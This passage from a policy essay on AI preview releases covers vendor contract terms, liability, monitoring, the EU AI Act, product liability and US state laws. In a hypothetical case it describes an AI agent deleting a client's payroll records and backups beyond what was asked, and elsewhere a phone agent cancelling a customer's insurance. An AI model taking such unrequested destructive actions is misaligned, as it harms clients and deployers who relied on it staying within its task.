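Tesla argues its software already makes roads safer, which would benefit bystanders as well as drivers. It says cars using FSD have seven times fewer major collisions than the US average. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles in North America, or one every 5.3 million miles.

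The main objection is that Tesla compares different kinds of crash. It mostly counts its own crashes when an airbag or similar device deploys, but the national figure includes any crash after which a car needed towing, and many of those are too mild to set off an airbag. The same federal data also identify airbag crashes, though Tesla says the towing figures are the closest match in severity. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, used the airbag crashes to check an earlier Tesla claim for Reuters. Tesla had said, combining FSD and Autopilot, that its cars went ten times farther between crashes. Benedetti found that they went about three times farther. Part of the remaining advantage is due to age, since the average Tesla is about 4 years old and the average US vehicle nearly 13.

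A better comparison is between Teslas using FSD and manually driven Teslas, which removes most of the difference in age and equipment. Tesla's *Article 39*, a summary of its safety studies, reports 40–69% fewer major collisions with FSD than with manual driving and active safety features. This is the company's strongest evidence, but drivers choose when to use FSD and may turn it off in difficult conditions. Tesla also counts a crash against FSD only if the software was on within five seconds of impact, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Koopman concludes that a fair comparison might show FSD to be either safer or more dangerous.

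Tesla's separate figure for Autopilot, one crash per 6.36 million miles in the third quarter of 2025, has a similar problem. Tesla intends Autopilot for highways, which have far fewer crashes per mile than city streets.

### The people no consent screen could reach

Benavides Leon had not bought the car and was not driving it, so even a perfect consent screen, read in full by McGee, would have given her no say in the risk. The mothers who took Makena could at least weigh the risks for their children, but nobody did that for her.

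Pedestrians never consent to ordinary traffic either, including learner drivers and badly maintained cars, but lawmakers set conditions for those risks on the public's behalf, such as driving tests and vehicle standards. Tesla did not need NHTSA's approval before it sold Autopilot, and the recall came only after investigators had hundreds of crashes to study.

The plaintiffs wanted Tesla to limit where drivers could use Autopilot, which would have protected Benavides Leon without needing her consent. Tesla had designed Autopilot for divided, limited-access highways, which have no stop signs and few pedestrians, but drivers could turn it on wherever there were lane markings. A limit would have worked even if a driver ignored every warning, though drivers would have lost some convenience on smaller roads, and perhaps some safety if Autopilot helps there.

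## What preview contracts say about liability and monitoring

A business that uses a previewed AI model has usually accepted terms under which the developer pays it little or nothing if the model causes a loss. Naibel Benavides Leon, by contrast, had no contract with Tesla, so her family could ask a jury to make the company pay. Large customers can negotiate private contracts, starting from the published terms.

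### What the published terms offer

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), dated 13 November, cover anything the company offers on an "alpha, preview, early access, or beta basis". Customers receive these services as is, with no indemnity and no assurance that their content will not be lost or damaged. OpenAI's main business agreement, dated 1 January 2026, also rules out all liability for such services, according to *No liability for Beta Services* (2026) from ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms. Anthropic's undated *Service Specific Terms* cap the company's liability at $1,000 or the customer's fees for the past 12 months, whichever is less.

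The table below also draws on the May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement and on Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* dates to June 2025. The Azure column combines Microsoft's preview terms, updated in November 2026, with its undated general terms for online services.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | None | None | None |
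| Indemnity | None | None | No copyright protection for early access previews |
| Most the provider will pay | Nothing | $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less | Left to the customer's main agreement |
| Support | Possibly none | No promise in the beta terms | Possibly none, and no guaranteed service level |
| Permitted use and data | Offered for testing and evaluation, with less security auditing than usual | May be unsuitable for live use | Early access previews: internal tests only, with no live use and no personal data |
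| Right to withdraw the service | Can change it at any time without notice | Offers it only temporarily | Can end it at any time without notice |
| Feedback | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Confidentiality | Each side protects the other's secrets | Each side protects the other's secrets | The customer's use of an early access preview is itself confidential |

Google has a similar ban on live use, but with large exceptions. Under Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, last changed after April 2026, customers may not use a preview commercially or show its output to outsiders without written permission. The ban does not apply to paid preview products or to listed models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, when customers use them through Google's platform for building AI agents, which is where a preview is most likely to reach the public.

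Amazon's terms matter because some GPT-5.6 partners may have used the model through Amazon's Bedrock service. Amazon also provides beta services as is, according to ConductAtlas' *Beta Service as-is warranty disclaimer*, which notes that the company changed its service terms in August 2026. Amazon may delete a customer's content when access to a beta service ends, and it doesn't promise to move that content to the finished version (ConductAtlas' *Beta Service Content Deletion on Termination*). SaaSGuard, an unofficial guide to software contracts, quotes a clause that gives Amazon ownership of whatever customers report about their tests.

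Microsoft's ban on live use is more valuable to people outside the contract than any of the liability clauses. It would have kept the previewed model off the insurance company's telephone line, so the caller would not have needed to consent to anything. But a customer can still connect the model to a live system despite the ban, just as George McGee took his eyes off the road despite Tesla's warnings.

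An earlier version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* described beta services as "not suitable for production use", meaning use in a live product. The current version says only that they may not be suitable, and it keeps the $1,000 limit.

### What changes when the preview ends

Once a model is generally available, OpenAI promises in its May 2025 agreement that the model will work broadly as documented, and OpenAI's liability limit rises from zero to the customer's fees for the past 12 months. That limit is still in the 2026 version, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. Anthropic's limit also rises to 12 months' fees, but the company still does not promise accurate output.

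At general availability, both companies also begin to cover some claims by outsiders, but only claims about intellectual property, such as copyright. The developer may defend the customer in court if the model copies a publisher's text, but it does not have to if the model cancels a homeowner's insurance.

These protections depend on what the developer calls the release, not on how much testing it has done. OpenAI never wrote a system card for GPT-4.1, but customers had the ordinary protections because OpenAI did not call the model a preview. A developer could finish every test and still owe customers nothing while it kept the preview label. If OpenAI's standard terms applied to the GPT-5.6 partners, their protection improved on 9 July, although the price and the warning about unrequested actions stayed the same.

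### Who pays when an agent deletes a client's records

Suppose a payroll company spends $40,000 a year with a developer and connects a model still in preview to its clients' files. An employee asks the model to remove duplicate entries. The model instead deletes all of one client's staff records, along with the only backup it can reach. The client spends $120,000 rebuilding the records and loses $180,000 of business, for a total loss of $300,000.

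The client first claims against the payroll company, because its contract is with that company. If the contract limits claims to $250,000, the client recovers that much and bears the remaining $50,000 itself. The payroll company then asks the developer to share the cost.

| | OpenAI, during preview | Anthropic, during preview | Either, after general availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | Nothing | At most $1,000 | At most $40,000 |
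| Payroll company bears | $250,000 | At least $249,000 | At least $210,000 |
| Client bears | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The developer would probably pay less than these maximums. Anthropic's general terms exclude compensation for lost data. OpenAI's exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. The payroll company would also have to show that the deletion broke one of OpenAI's promises. After general availability, OpenAI's liability limit does not apply if OpenAI was grossly negligent, but the beta clause has no such exception.

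The client could instead sue the developer directly. It never accepted the developer's terms, so the liability limits in those terms do not bind it, but it would have to prove that the developer was at fault. Even if the client won, the payroll company might end up paying. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, a customer must cover OpenAI's losses from third-party claims related to the customer's application, and the usual liability limit does not apply to that obligation. OpenAI could therefore pay the client $300,000 and then demand that amount from the payroll company, which spent $40,000 on OpenAI's services.

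Anthropic's version is narrower. The customer must cover claims related to data it supplied, or to any use that breaks certain Anthropic rules. Anthropic might argue that the deleted records were data the customer had supplied, but the payroll company could reply that the claim was about the model's behaviour.

Microsoft goes further for uses in which a failure could kill or injure someone or cause physical damage. The customer must cover every resulting claim against Microsoft, without limit, even a claim that Microsoft was negligent. A hospital or factory could owe Microsoft far more than it paid for the service. This rule applies to finished online services as well as previews.

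If the payroll company goes bankrupt, the client may recover nothing from it. Other customers may not hear about the case, because OpenAI and Anthropic send disputes with business customers to arbitration, which is usually private.

### What the developer and the deployer can each see

AI developers monitor for dangerous requests mainly with automated systems. According to its developer guide, OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If a customer repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the high-risk requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the customer's whole organisation.

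To avoid this, a deployer can attach to each request a code unique to the user who sent it. The deployer makes the code by scrambling the user's email address or account number, so OpenAI can recognise a repeat offender without learning the person's name. OpenAI can then block that person instead of thousands of innocent users. OpenAI recommends these codes but does not require them. It cannot currently reverse a block on an individual, so a deployer may have to tell a legitimate researcher that their access is permanently lost.

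This system would probably miss the payroll deletion. OpenAI's guide says the company currently blocks individuals over suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, and a request to remove duplicate payroll entries looks harmless. The deployer is much better placed to catch the mistake. It can require a human to approve deletions, keep backups out of the model's reach and read the client's complaint. OpenAI's service terms make customers responsible for supervising its agents and for whatever those agents do.

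But the payroll company cannot tell whether other customers have lost records in the same way. The developer can find out only if it has the data and somebody tells it the deletions were mistakes.

Some customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the developer agrees not to keep their requests or the model's answers. A business can have good reasons for this, since payroll files contain salaries and bank details. The developer can still screen requests as they arrive, but if the payroll company complains two weeks later, the developer has no record to examine and cannot search other customers' sessions for the same fault. The deployer's own records may then be the only evidence.

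Anthropic now reserves the right to designate a model as a "Covered Model" and then keep and review customers' data for safety, even if it has promised not to retain it. This also applies to customers who use Anthropic's models through Amazon's or Google's cloud, where Anthropic otherwise has no access to what they send or receive. The change makes monitoring easier but removes a privacy protection that some customers may have relied on when they chose Anthropic.

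Microsoft's staff may read data from generative AI previews if an automatic system flags it as possible abuse, and SaaSGuard (2026) reports that Google may record suspicious prompts for review. These checks are designed to catch misuse, so they might miss an honest request that went wrong.

The contracts do little to make customers report such accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both require a customer to tell them promptly if someone breaks into its account, but they make feedback about the service optional. Microsoft invites customers to report unexpected behaviour by preview models through its support service. If the payroll company was using one of Microsoft's early access previews, the confidentiality rule could stop it from warning other companies.

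### Whether accepting the terms is informed consent

Customers who agree to use a service "as is" accept its unknown faults, but their consent is informed only if they are also told about the known ones, which most of these terms do not describe. Microsoft comes closest by warning that some preview models may behave unexpectedly, produce more harmful content or be easier to jailbreak. It also makes customers responsible for reading the model card. This is fair if the card is available when customers get access to the model, but the first business customers of Grok 4 would have had to wait 42 days for one.

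A company with its own lawyers and engineers can still give something close to informed consent. It can ask which tests are unfinished, try the model on copies of its data and keep using the older version if the answers are poor. It can also negotiate a higher limit on liability, but it would need to word that clause carefully because OpenAI's service terms override conflicting agreements with the customer.

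Small businesses have much less choice. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, treats its customer agreement as binding once a customer first uses any service, even if the customer never clicked to accept it. A small firm also can't easily find a supplier with more generous terms. ConductAtlas found clauses of the same general type as OpenAI's beta disclaimer on 281 of the 343 platforms it tracks, although its category is broad enough to include disclaimers about other companies' content.

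Consumers are in the weakest position. OpenAI's terms for its personal agents, called Dots, make the user responsible for purchases an agent makes on their behalf. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI's consumer terms also require users to take any dispute to individual arbitration unless they opt out in writing within 30 days of opening the account. A user who first learns of a fault in the second month is too late to opt out and keep their right to go to court. Clicking "accept" shows that a user wanted the product, but it is little evidence that they understood the risk.

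Some laws make parts of preview contracts unenforceable, and OpenAI's beta clause disclaims warranties only as far as the law allows. In November 2023, Google Cloud rewrote several sections of its terms to comply with Australia's law on unfair contracts, which protects small businesses as well as consumers. Customers in other countries may have fewer rights when they use the same software.

### Who can best carry the loss

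Developers have a reasonable case for limiting their liability. Nobody has to use a preview, and the customer can usually choose an older model. The customer also knows, as the developer doesn't, whether it will use the model to summarise meeting notes or to manage the only copy of a client's records, and it can prevent most of the damage cheaply by keeping a backup. A single fault could also affect thousands of customers on the same day, which might bankrupt a developer that had promised to cover all their losses.

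Previews are sometimes free or cheap, which makes a low liability limit easier to defend. That argument does not apply to GPT-5.6, because the partners paid full price.

Uncertainty about the risk also justifies limiting the developer's liability less than it seems to, because the developer usually knows more about the risk than anyone else. It has the unfinished test results and its staff's reports, yet it bears the smallest share of the loss. Anthropic's contract caps its liability at $1,000 whether the company disclosed a fault, overlooked it or knew about it and said nothing. Such a cap gives a developer almost no financial reason to share bad results early, though its reputation and the threat of lawsuits from outsiders may still encourage it to. A cap is much easier to justify for faults nobody could have found than for faults the developer already knew about.

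Insurance covers only some of the remaining losses. Standard American general liability policies cover injuries and damage to physical property but exclude lost electronic data, so the payroll company would need a cyber policy or one that covers professional mistakes in technology work. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A business whose insurer adopts them could have no cover even for an injury involving generative AI.

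Some insurers sell protection against AI mistakes. In 2025 the start-up Armilla, working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began offering a policy that pays for certain losses when a model performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. Such a policy suits a stable, well-tested model better than a preview, which the developer may change every week.

Preview terms also make customers harder to insure. An insurer that pays a claim can normally pursue whoever caused the loss, but it has only the rights its customer had. An insurer that paid the payroll company's $250,000 claim could recover at most $1,000 from Anthropic under the preview terms and nothing from OpenAI, so it has reason to charge more or refuse cover. Many policies also exclude debts that a business owes only because it signed a contract, which could include any money the payroll company owes under its promise to cover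 OpenAI's losses.

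## What the law requires when AI is tested on real users

Preview contracts bind only the companies that sign them, so someone who calls one of those companies and speaks to its AI has to rely on legislation. The European Union has the most detailed rules on testing unfinished AI on real people. They resemble the rules for drug trials, but they apply only to a limited list of uses and largely don't cover the general-purpose models behind most previews.

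### Testing under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including screening job applicants, marking exams and deciding who can borrow money. Article 60 sets conditions for testing such a system on real people before it goes on sale.

Suppose a software firm has built a tool that ranks job applicants, and an employer agrees to try it on real applications. The firm must first write a test plan covering its aims, methods, participants, duration and monitoring, and send it to the national authority that supervises product safety. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law requires an explicit answer. The firm must also register the test in an EU database.

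The test can last up to six months, and the firm can extend it by another six if it first explains to the authority why it needs the time. The firm must tell the employer everything relevant to deciding whether to take part, and the two must sign an agreement dividing their responsibilities. Both must assign qualified people to supervise the test. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the tool's decisions.

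Reversibility is probably the most useful of these conditions, because it limits the damage from faults that nobody predicted. An employer, for example, can reread a rejected application. The insurance company could have met this condition by having a human confirm each cancellation before it took effect.

The applicants must agree before the test begins. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 61*, the firm has to tell them:

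- what the test is for and what inconvenience it may cause
- how it will run and how long they will be involved
- that they can refuse, or withdraw at any time, without giving a reason or suffering for it
- how to ask for a decision to be reversed or disregarded
- the test's registration number and whom to contact

This consent requires less disclosure than consent to an unapproved drug. The list includes "possible inconvenience" but omits known risks and who pays if the test does harm, both of which the FDA's template form for expanded access covers. An applicant could therefore sign a complete form without learning that the tool had misread a fifth of the applications in the firm's own trials.

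Police forces can test a system without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. In that case the test must not have any negative effect on the people involved, and their personal data must be deleted afterwards.

If something goes seriously wrong, the firm must report it to the authority. It must also fix the problem immediately, suspend the test until it has done so, or end the test. Inspectors can arrive unannounced. The firm is liable for any damage under "applicable Union and national liability law", so an injured applicant has to use the ordinary rules and gets no new right to compensation from Article 60.

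### Which systems the testing rules cover

The EU AI Act puts these duties on the "provider", the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. In the insurance case, the provider of the phone agent is the telephone supplier, not the developer of the language model inside it. The duties probably wouldn't apply to the supplier either, because the high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not home insurance, and the phone agent does neither job.

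In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended Article 60 to AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. For cars, aircraft, trains and machinery, a new Article 60a lets each country decide whether to allow tests. A country that allows them must agree on a plan with the company and apply most of Article 60's conditions, including consent.

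Article 60a of the EU AI Act omits the condition that people can reverse the system's decisions. This is understandable for cars, since nobody can reverse a car's decision to turn into oncoming traffic. But the consent requirement may not protect pedestrians either, because it covers only people who participate in a test, and a pedestrian does not obviously participate. Someone like Naibel Benavides Leon would depend mostly on a general requirement that each country ensure a high level of protection for health and safety.

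The Digital Omnibus also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not postpone Articles 60 and 61, which have applied since 2 August 2026.

For now, the AI Act places more requirements on a firm that tests a high-risk system carefully than on one that goes straight to market. A firm whose recruitment tool is ready in early 2027 needs a plan, an official's approval and consent from every applicant to test it under Article 60, but needs none of these to put it on sale. If it sells the tool before the December 2027 deadline, the high-risk duties will generally not apply until it significantly changes the design. Data protection law applies either way. The legal definition of a high-risk system is also among the postponed rules, so firms may make little use of Article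 60 before the deadline.

Another change in the Digital Omnibus applies when a company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, for example by using a general chatbot to rank job applicants. The original provider must then tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it technical access for testing. This comes closer than any preview contract to a duty to share bad test results. But the original provider can avoid it by clearly stating that customers may not use its system for high-risk purposes, and the duty does not begin until December 2027.

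### Whether a limited preview counts as a market release

The developer of a general-purpose model has different duties under the EU AI Act, and most of them begin when it places the model on the market. That means first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a business, whether or not anyone pays. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that research, testing and development before that point are exempt.

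The EU AI Act's research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for a particular purpose, and Article 60 provides no procedure for developers of general-purpose models. A limited preview of such a model is therefore either a market release, with all the duties attached, or exempt research, with almost none.

Another law firm, CMS, argues in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that Anthropic could probably treat Project Glasswing, its preview for companies repairing software flaws, as exempt research or testing. CMS also doubts whether the Act would apply to a model that Anthropic had blocked in Europe.

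The argument is weaker for a preview like GPT-5.6's, whose partners paid the full price. The EU's code of practice for developers is also evidence against it. The code's examples of safety measures include giving access only to vetted users and then "gradually expanding access based on post-market monitoring". Post-market monitoring starts when a model goes on the market, so this example suggests that some restricted releases count as market releases.

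The uncertainty had practical effects in the spring of 2026, when the European Commission, the EU's executive, tried for weeks to get access to Mythos Preview and failed, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Most of the companies that had the model were American. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that the EU would make sure it received access, "if needed", once its enforcement powers began that August. CMS notes that those powers let the Commission fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, including for refusing to let the Commission evaluate a model.

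### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that refuse, as Meta did in 2025, have to show it another way. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to the most advanced models, and the independent experts who led the drafting expected it to cover 5 to 15 companies.

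A developer that signs the code must complete a full risk assessment before it places a model on the market, and must not release the model if the risks are unacceptable. The code also sets a deadline of two weeks before release, which CMS applies to this assessment, but in the code it applies to the company's general safety framework.

The developer must also send a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, by the time the model goes on the market. The report can be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer immediately sends an interim report. The interim report has to explain why the developer thinks the risks are acceptable, how it decided to go ahead, and whether the model changes the wider risks from AI.

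The detailed test results and any outside evaluators' reports can come later, so the AI Office may get the developer's conclusion three weeks before the evidence. This is still much better than an unfinished assessment, since only the paperwork can be late.

Fifteen business days is normally 21 calendar days. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have missed a deadline of that length by about a day, and xAI's for Grok 4 by three weeks. Both models came out before the code was published, and the comparison is inexact because model cards are public, while the code's report goes to regulators. A developer has to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the largest risks, and the code sets no deadline for it. Even under the code, a business that had connected Grok 4 to its product could still have been waiting for a report that regulators already had.

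#### Lighter duties for models like earlier ones

OpenAI gave no system card for GPT-4.1 because it had more capable models. The code accepts a stricter version of that reasoning. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one if:

- it does not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause a given large-scale risk
- the new model scores no higher on relevant tests of capability, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk
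- it knows of no difference in behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk

The developer then does not have to arrange outside evaluations, publish a summary or update its report every six months. It must still report to the AI Office and justify the comparison.

The third condition improves on OpenAI's reasoning by covering behaviour and safeguards as well as capability. Its weakness is that the earlier model may never have gone through the code's full assessment. Any model on the market before the code appeared in July 2025 can serve as the reference if the developer knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A new model may therefore get lighter treatment because it resembles an old one that nobody assessed to the same standard.

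#### Monitoring and incident reports

Developers that sign the code must monitor their models from market release until retirement. They can choose their methods, such as collecting user feedback, running anonymous reporting channels or paying people who find faults. Unless a model qualifies for the lighter duties, developers must also give independent evaluators free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Developers generally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. That gives these evaluators more independence than OpenAI allows its pre-release evaluators.

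The code also sets deadlines for telling the authorities about serious incidents, counted from when the developer learns of its model's involvement:

| What the model helped to cause | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

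CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices" and could meaningfully improve safety if companies adopt it widely. But the chapter focuses on large-scale dangers, and every signatory must assess four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, major cyberattacks and mass manipulation. If a model deletes one client's payroll records, the developer may not have to report it. A developer can also report only the incidents it learns about, and the code mostly asks it to make reporting easy for customers, without requiring them to report.

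### Who can claim under the new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It replaces a 1985 directive that did not mention software, and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's machine or the supplier's. The main exception is free, open-source software supplied outside any business.

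Liability is strict, but an injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. If a faulty model makes a finished product defective, the injured person can claim against the product's maker or the model's developer.

Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or loss of property or data. Lost property is excluded if the person used it only for work, and lost data is excluded if they used it for work at all.

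| Person harmed | Likely position under the directive |
|---|---|
| A pedestrian hit by a car because its driving software was defective | Can claim, without having bought or used anything |
| Someone whose family photographs a defective AI agent deletes | Can claim for the lost data |
| The caller whose home insurance the phone agent cancelled | Probably cannot claim for the missing insurance payment, which is a purely financial loss |
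| The business whose payroll records a model deleted | Cannot claim, because it is a company and the data was for work |

The directive would have let Benavides Leon's family bring a claim without proving carelessness. It does little for the losses that business previews are most likely to cause, because compensation for those still depends on contracts and each country's negligence law. In 2025 the Commission abandoned a separate proposal that would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove.

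Where the directive applies, a contract cannot take away an injured person's claim. OpenAI's exclusion of liability for beta services and Anthropic's $1,000 cap would have no effect against that person, though two companies can still agree on which of them ultimately pays. A "beta" label also provides little protection. Courts consider how a company presents its product, but according to the directive's introduction, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

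#### How the directive helps claimants with proof

An outsider would normally struggle to prove that a language model was defective. The directive makes this easier. Once a claimant has put forward a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.

The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the case is so technical that proving it is excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

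These rules matter a great deal in early access, where the developer holds the unfinished test results. A developer that refused to produce those results would risk losing on that point alone. The presumption about broken safety rules will be less useful at first, because the AI Act's high-risk duties do not start until December 2027.

#### Does an unfinished test count as undiscoverable?

Under the development risk defence, a company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when it released the product or while the product remained under its control. This defence probably does not help a developer whose tests are still running.

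The standard is objective. According to the directive's introduction, it depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not on what the company knew. A defect is discoverable if a test for it exists, even if the developer hasn't finished running it. OpenAI could not have relied on the defence for a fault that the UK AI Security Institute found with existing methods during the GPT-5.6 preview.

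The harder case is a known risk that no one can detect in a particular product. Courts applying the 1985 directive disagreed about this when patients caught viruses from donated blood. In 1999 an Amsterdam court accepted the defence for a patient's HIV infection, because no test at the time could have found the virus in that donation. In 2001 the English High Court rejected it for patients infected with hepatitis C. The blood authorities could not screen for the virus during part of the period when these infections occurred, but they knew that some blood carried it, and the judge held that the defence does not cover known risks.

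Under the English ruling, a developer could hardly ever use the defence for unrequested actions such as deleting files, because everyone in the industry knows that models sometimes take such actions. Under the Dutch ruling, the defence might succeed if no available test could have revealed the particular fault. Neither ruling helps a company that had a suitable test and released the model before completing the test.

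The defence seems strongest for failures nobody had thought of, but even then it may not last. A developer that runs a model on its own computers keeps control of it after release, so it has to keep up with new research. If outsiders publish a way to find the fault in March, the developer will struggle to argue in June that the fault was undiscoverable. Countries can also limit the defence for some products, so its availability may depend on where the injury happened.

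### What American law requires

The United States has no comparable federal statute, and the June 2026 executive order on AI oversight left government testing voluntary. Two states have passed laws on reporting.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In effect since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
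| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model, or before. The largest developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a company can't avoid the duty, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, by deciding for itself that a model is not at the frontier. (OpenAI has not published how much computing GPT-4.1 took, so it might have fallen below the line anyway.)

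Under the law, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to others for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A preview that customers pay for and build into their products looks like deployment, while a small test by invited specialists does not. The "alpha" access that some companies had before the GPT-5.6 preview may or may not count as deployment, depending on what they did with it.

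SB 53 requires a developer to report truthfully on the testing it has done, but not to finish that testing. CMS points out that the law does not forbid releasing a model with catastrophic risks, and considers a $1 million fine "hardly a major disincentive". That description of the fine is fair for companies of this size, although a public finding that a company had misled people about safety could hurt it more than the fine.

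SB 53 also requires reports only for extreme incidents. These include theft of a model or loss of control over it that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The flooded homeowner's loss is far below this threshold. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the fines do not go to victims.

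New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025, which would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to drop the ban and bring the bill much closer to California's law. The final version still gives companies far less time to report an incident than California's law does.

#### The proposed AI LEAD Act

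Compensation in the US mostly depends on state law, as it did in the Tesla case, and courts have not settled whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would set a national rule that treats AI systems as products and lets people sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or selling an unreasonably dangerous product. A deployer that substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it would be liable as if it were the developer. The bill would also restrict contract terms that waive people's rights or unreasonably limit a developer's liability.

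That division fits the insurance case fairly well. The developer would be responsible for the model's tendency to take actions nobody asked for, and the telephone supplier would be responsible if it had altered the model and made that tendency worse. The supplier's responsibility is less clear if it left the model unaltered but let the model cancel policies without a human check. That is neither modification nor deliberate misuse, so a claim against the supplier might have to rest on ordinary negligence.

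The bill has not become law. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its supporters would then have to introduce it again.

### India's two-week permission rule

India briefly went further than any of these laws. On 1 March 2024, its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent online platforms an advisory on "under-testing" and unreliable AI models. The ministry told companies to get the government's explicit permission before offering such a model to Indian users and to label its possible errors. It suggested using a pop-up message to inform users of them.

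The advisory followed a public row over an answer Google's Gemini had given about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. It alarmed Indian start-ups. The ministry had not defined "under-testing" or explained how to apply for permission, and lawyers questioned whether the ministry could create a licensing system by letter. Within days a minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the requirement was aimed at large platforms, not start-ups.

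On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission requirement but kept the labels and the suggested pop-up. Even this weaker rule would have changed Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, because users would have seen a label warning that the answers might be unreliable.

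## Proposals for dividing the duties, and whether the comparison with medicine holds

India dropped its permission rule after two weeks, but people keep proposing that AI models should need official approval before release. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said new models should come out "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). In October the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called for a similar system, as Shibu (2026) reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a law proposed in December, would go further by requiring independent safety testing before use and banning the most dangerous systems.

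Other, more modest proposals would make the rules for early access public, or divide decisions and losses between the developer and the deployer.

### Official approval before release

Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product until a regulator accepts experimental evidence that it is safe. *Certified Safe* (2024) works out how this could apply to frontier models, mainly by copying how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft. A developer planning to train a model above a certain size would first need a new agency's permission. During training, the agency would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. If the model met them all, the agency would issue a card stating the conditions under which the developer could release the model.

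Such a card could allow early access on strict terms, for example for 20 named companies working on copies of their data. A release outside those terms would break the law, whereas Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India bypassed only a private arrangement.

*Certified Safe* draws on work by Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell. They think a simple copy of drug approval would suit frontier models badly, partly because it is hard to say what the product is when several companies share the work of building and deploying it. But they also see a strength in drug approval, which is that a drug company has good reason not to cheat because it will need the regulator's approval for its next product too. AI developers replace their best models at least once a year, which should give them the same reason. Boeing, by contrast, rarely needs approval for a new type of aircraft, and it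 hid what it knew about unsafe systems while the FAA was certifying the 737 MAX.

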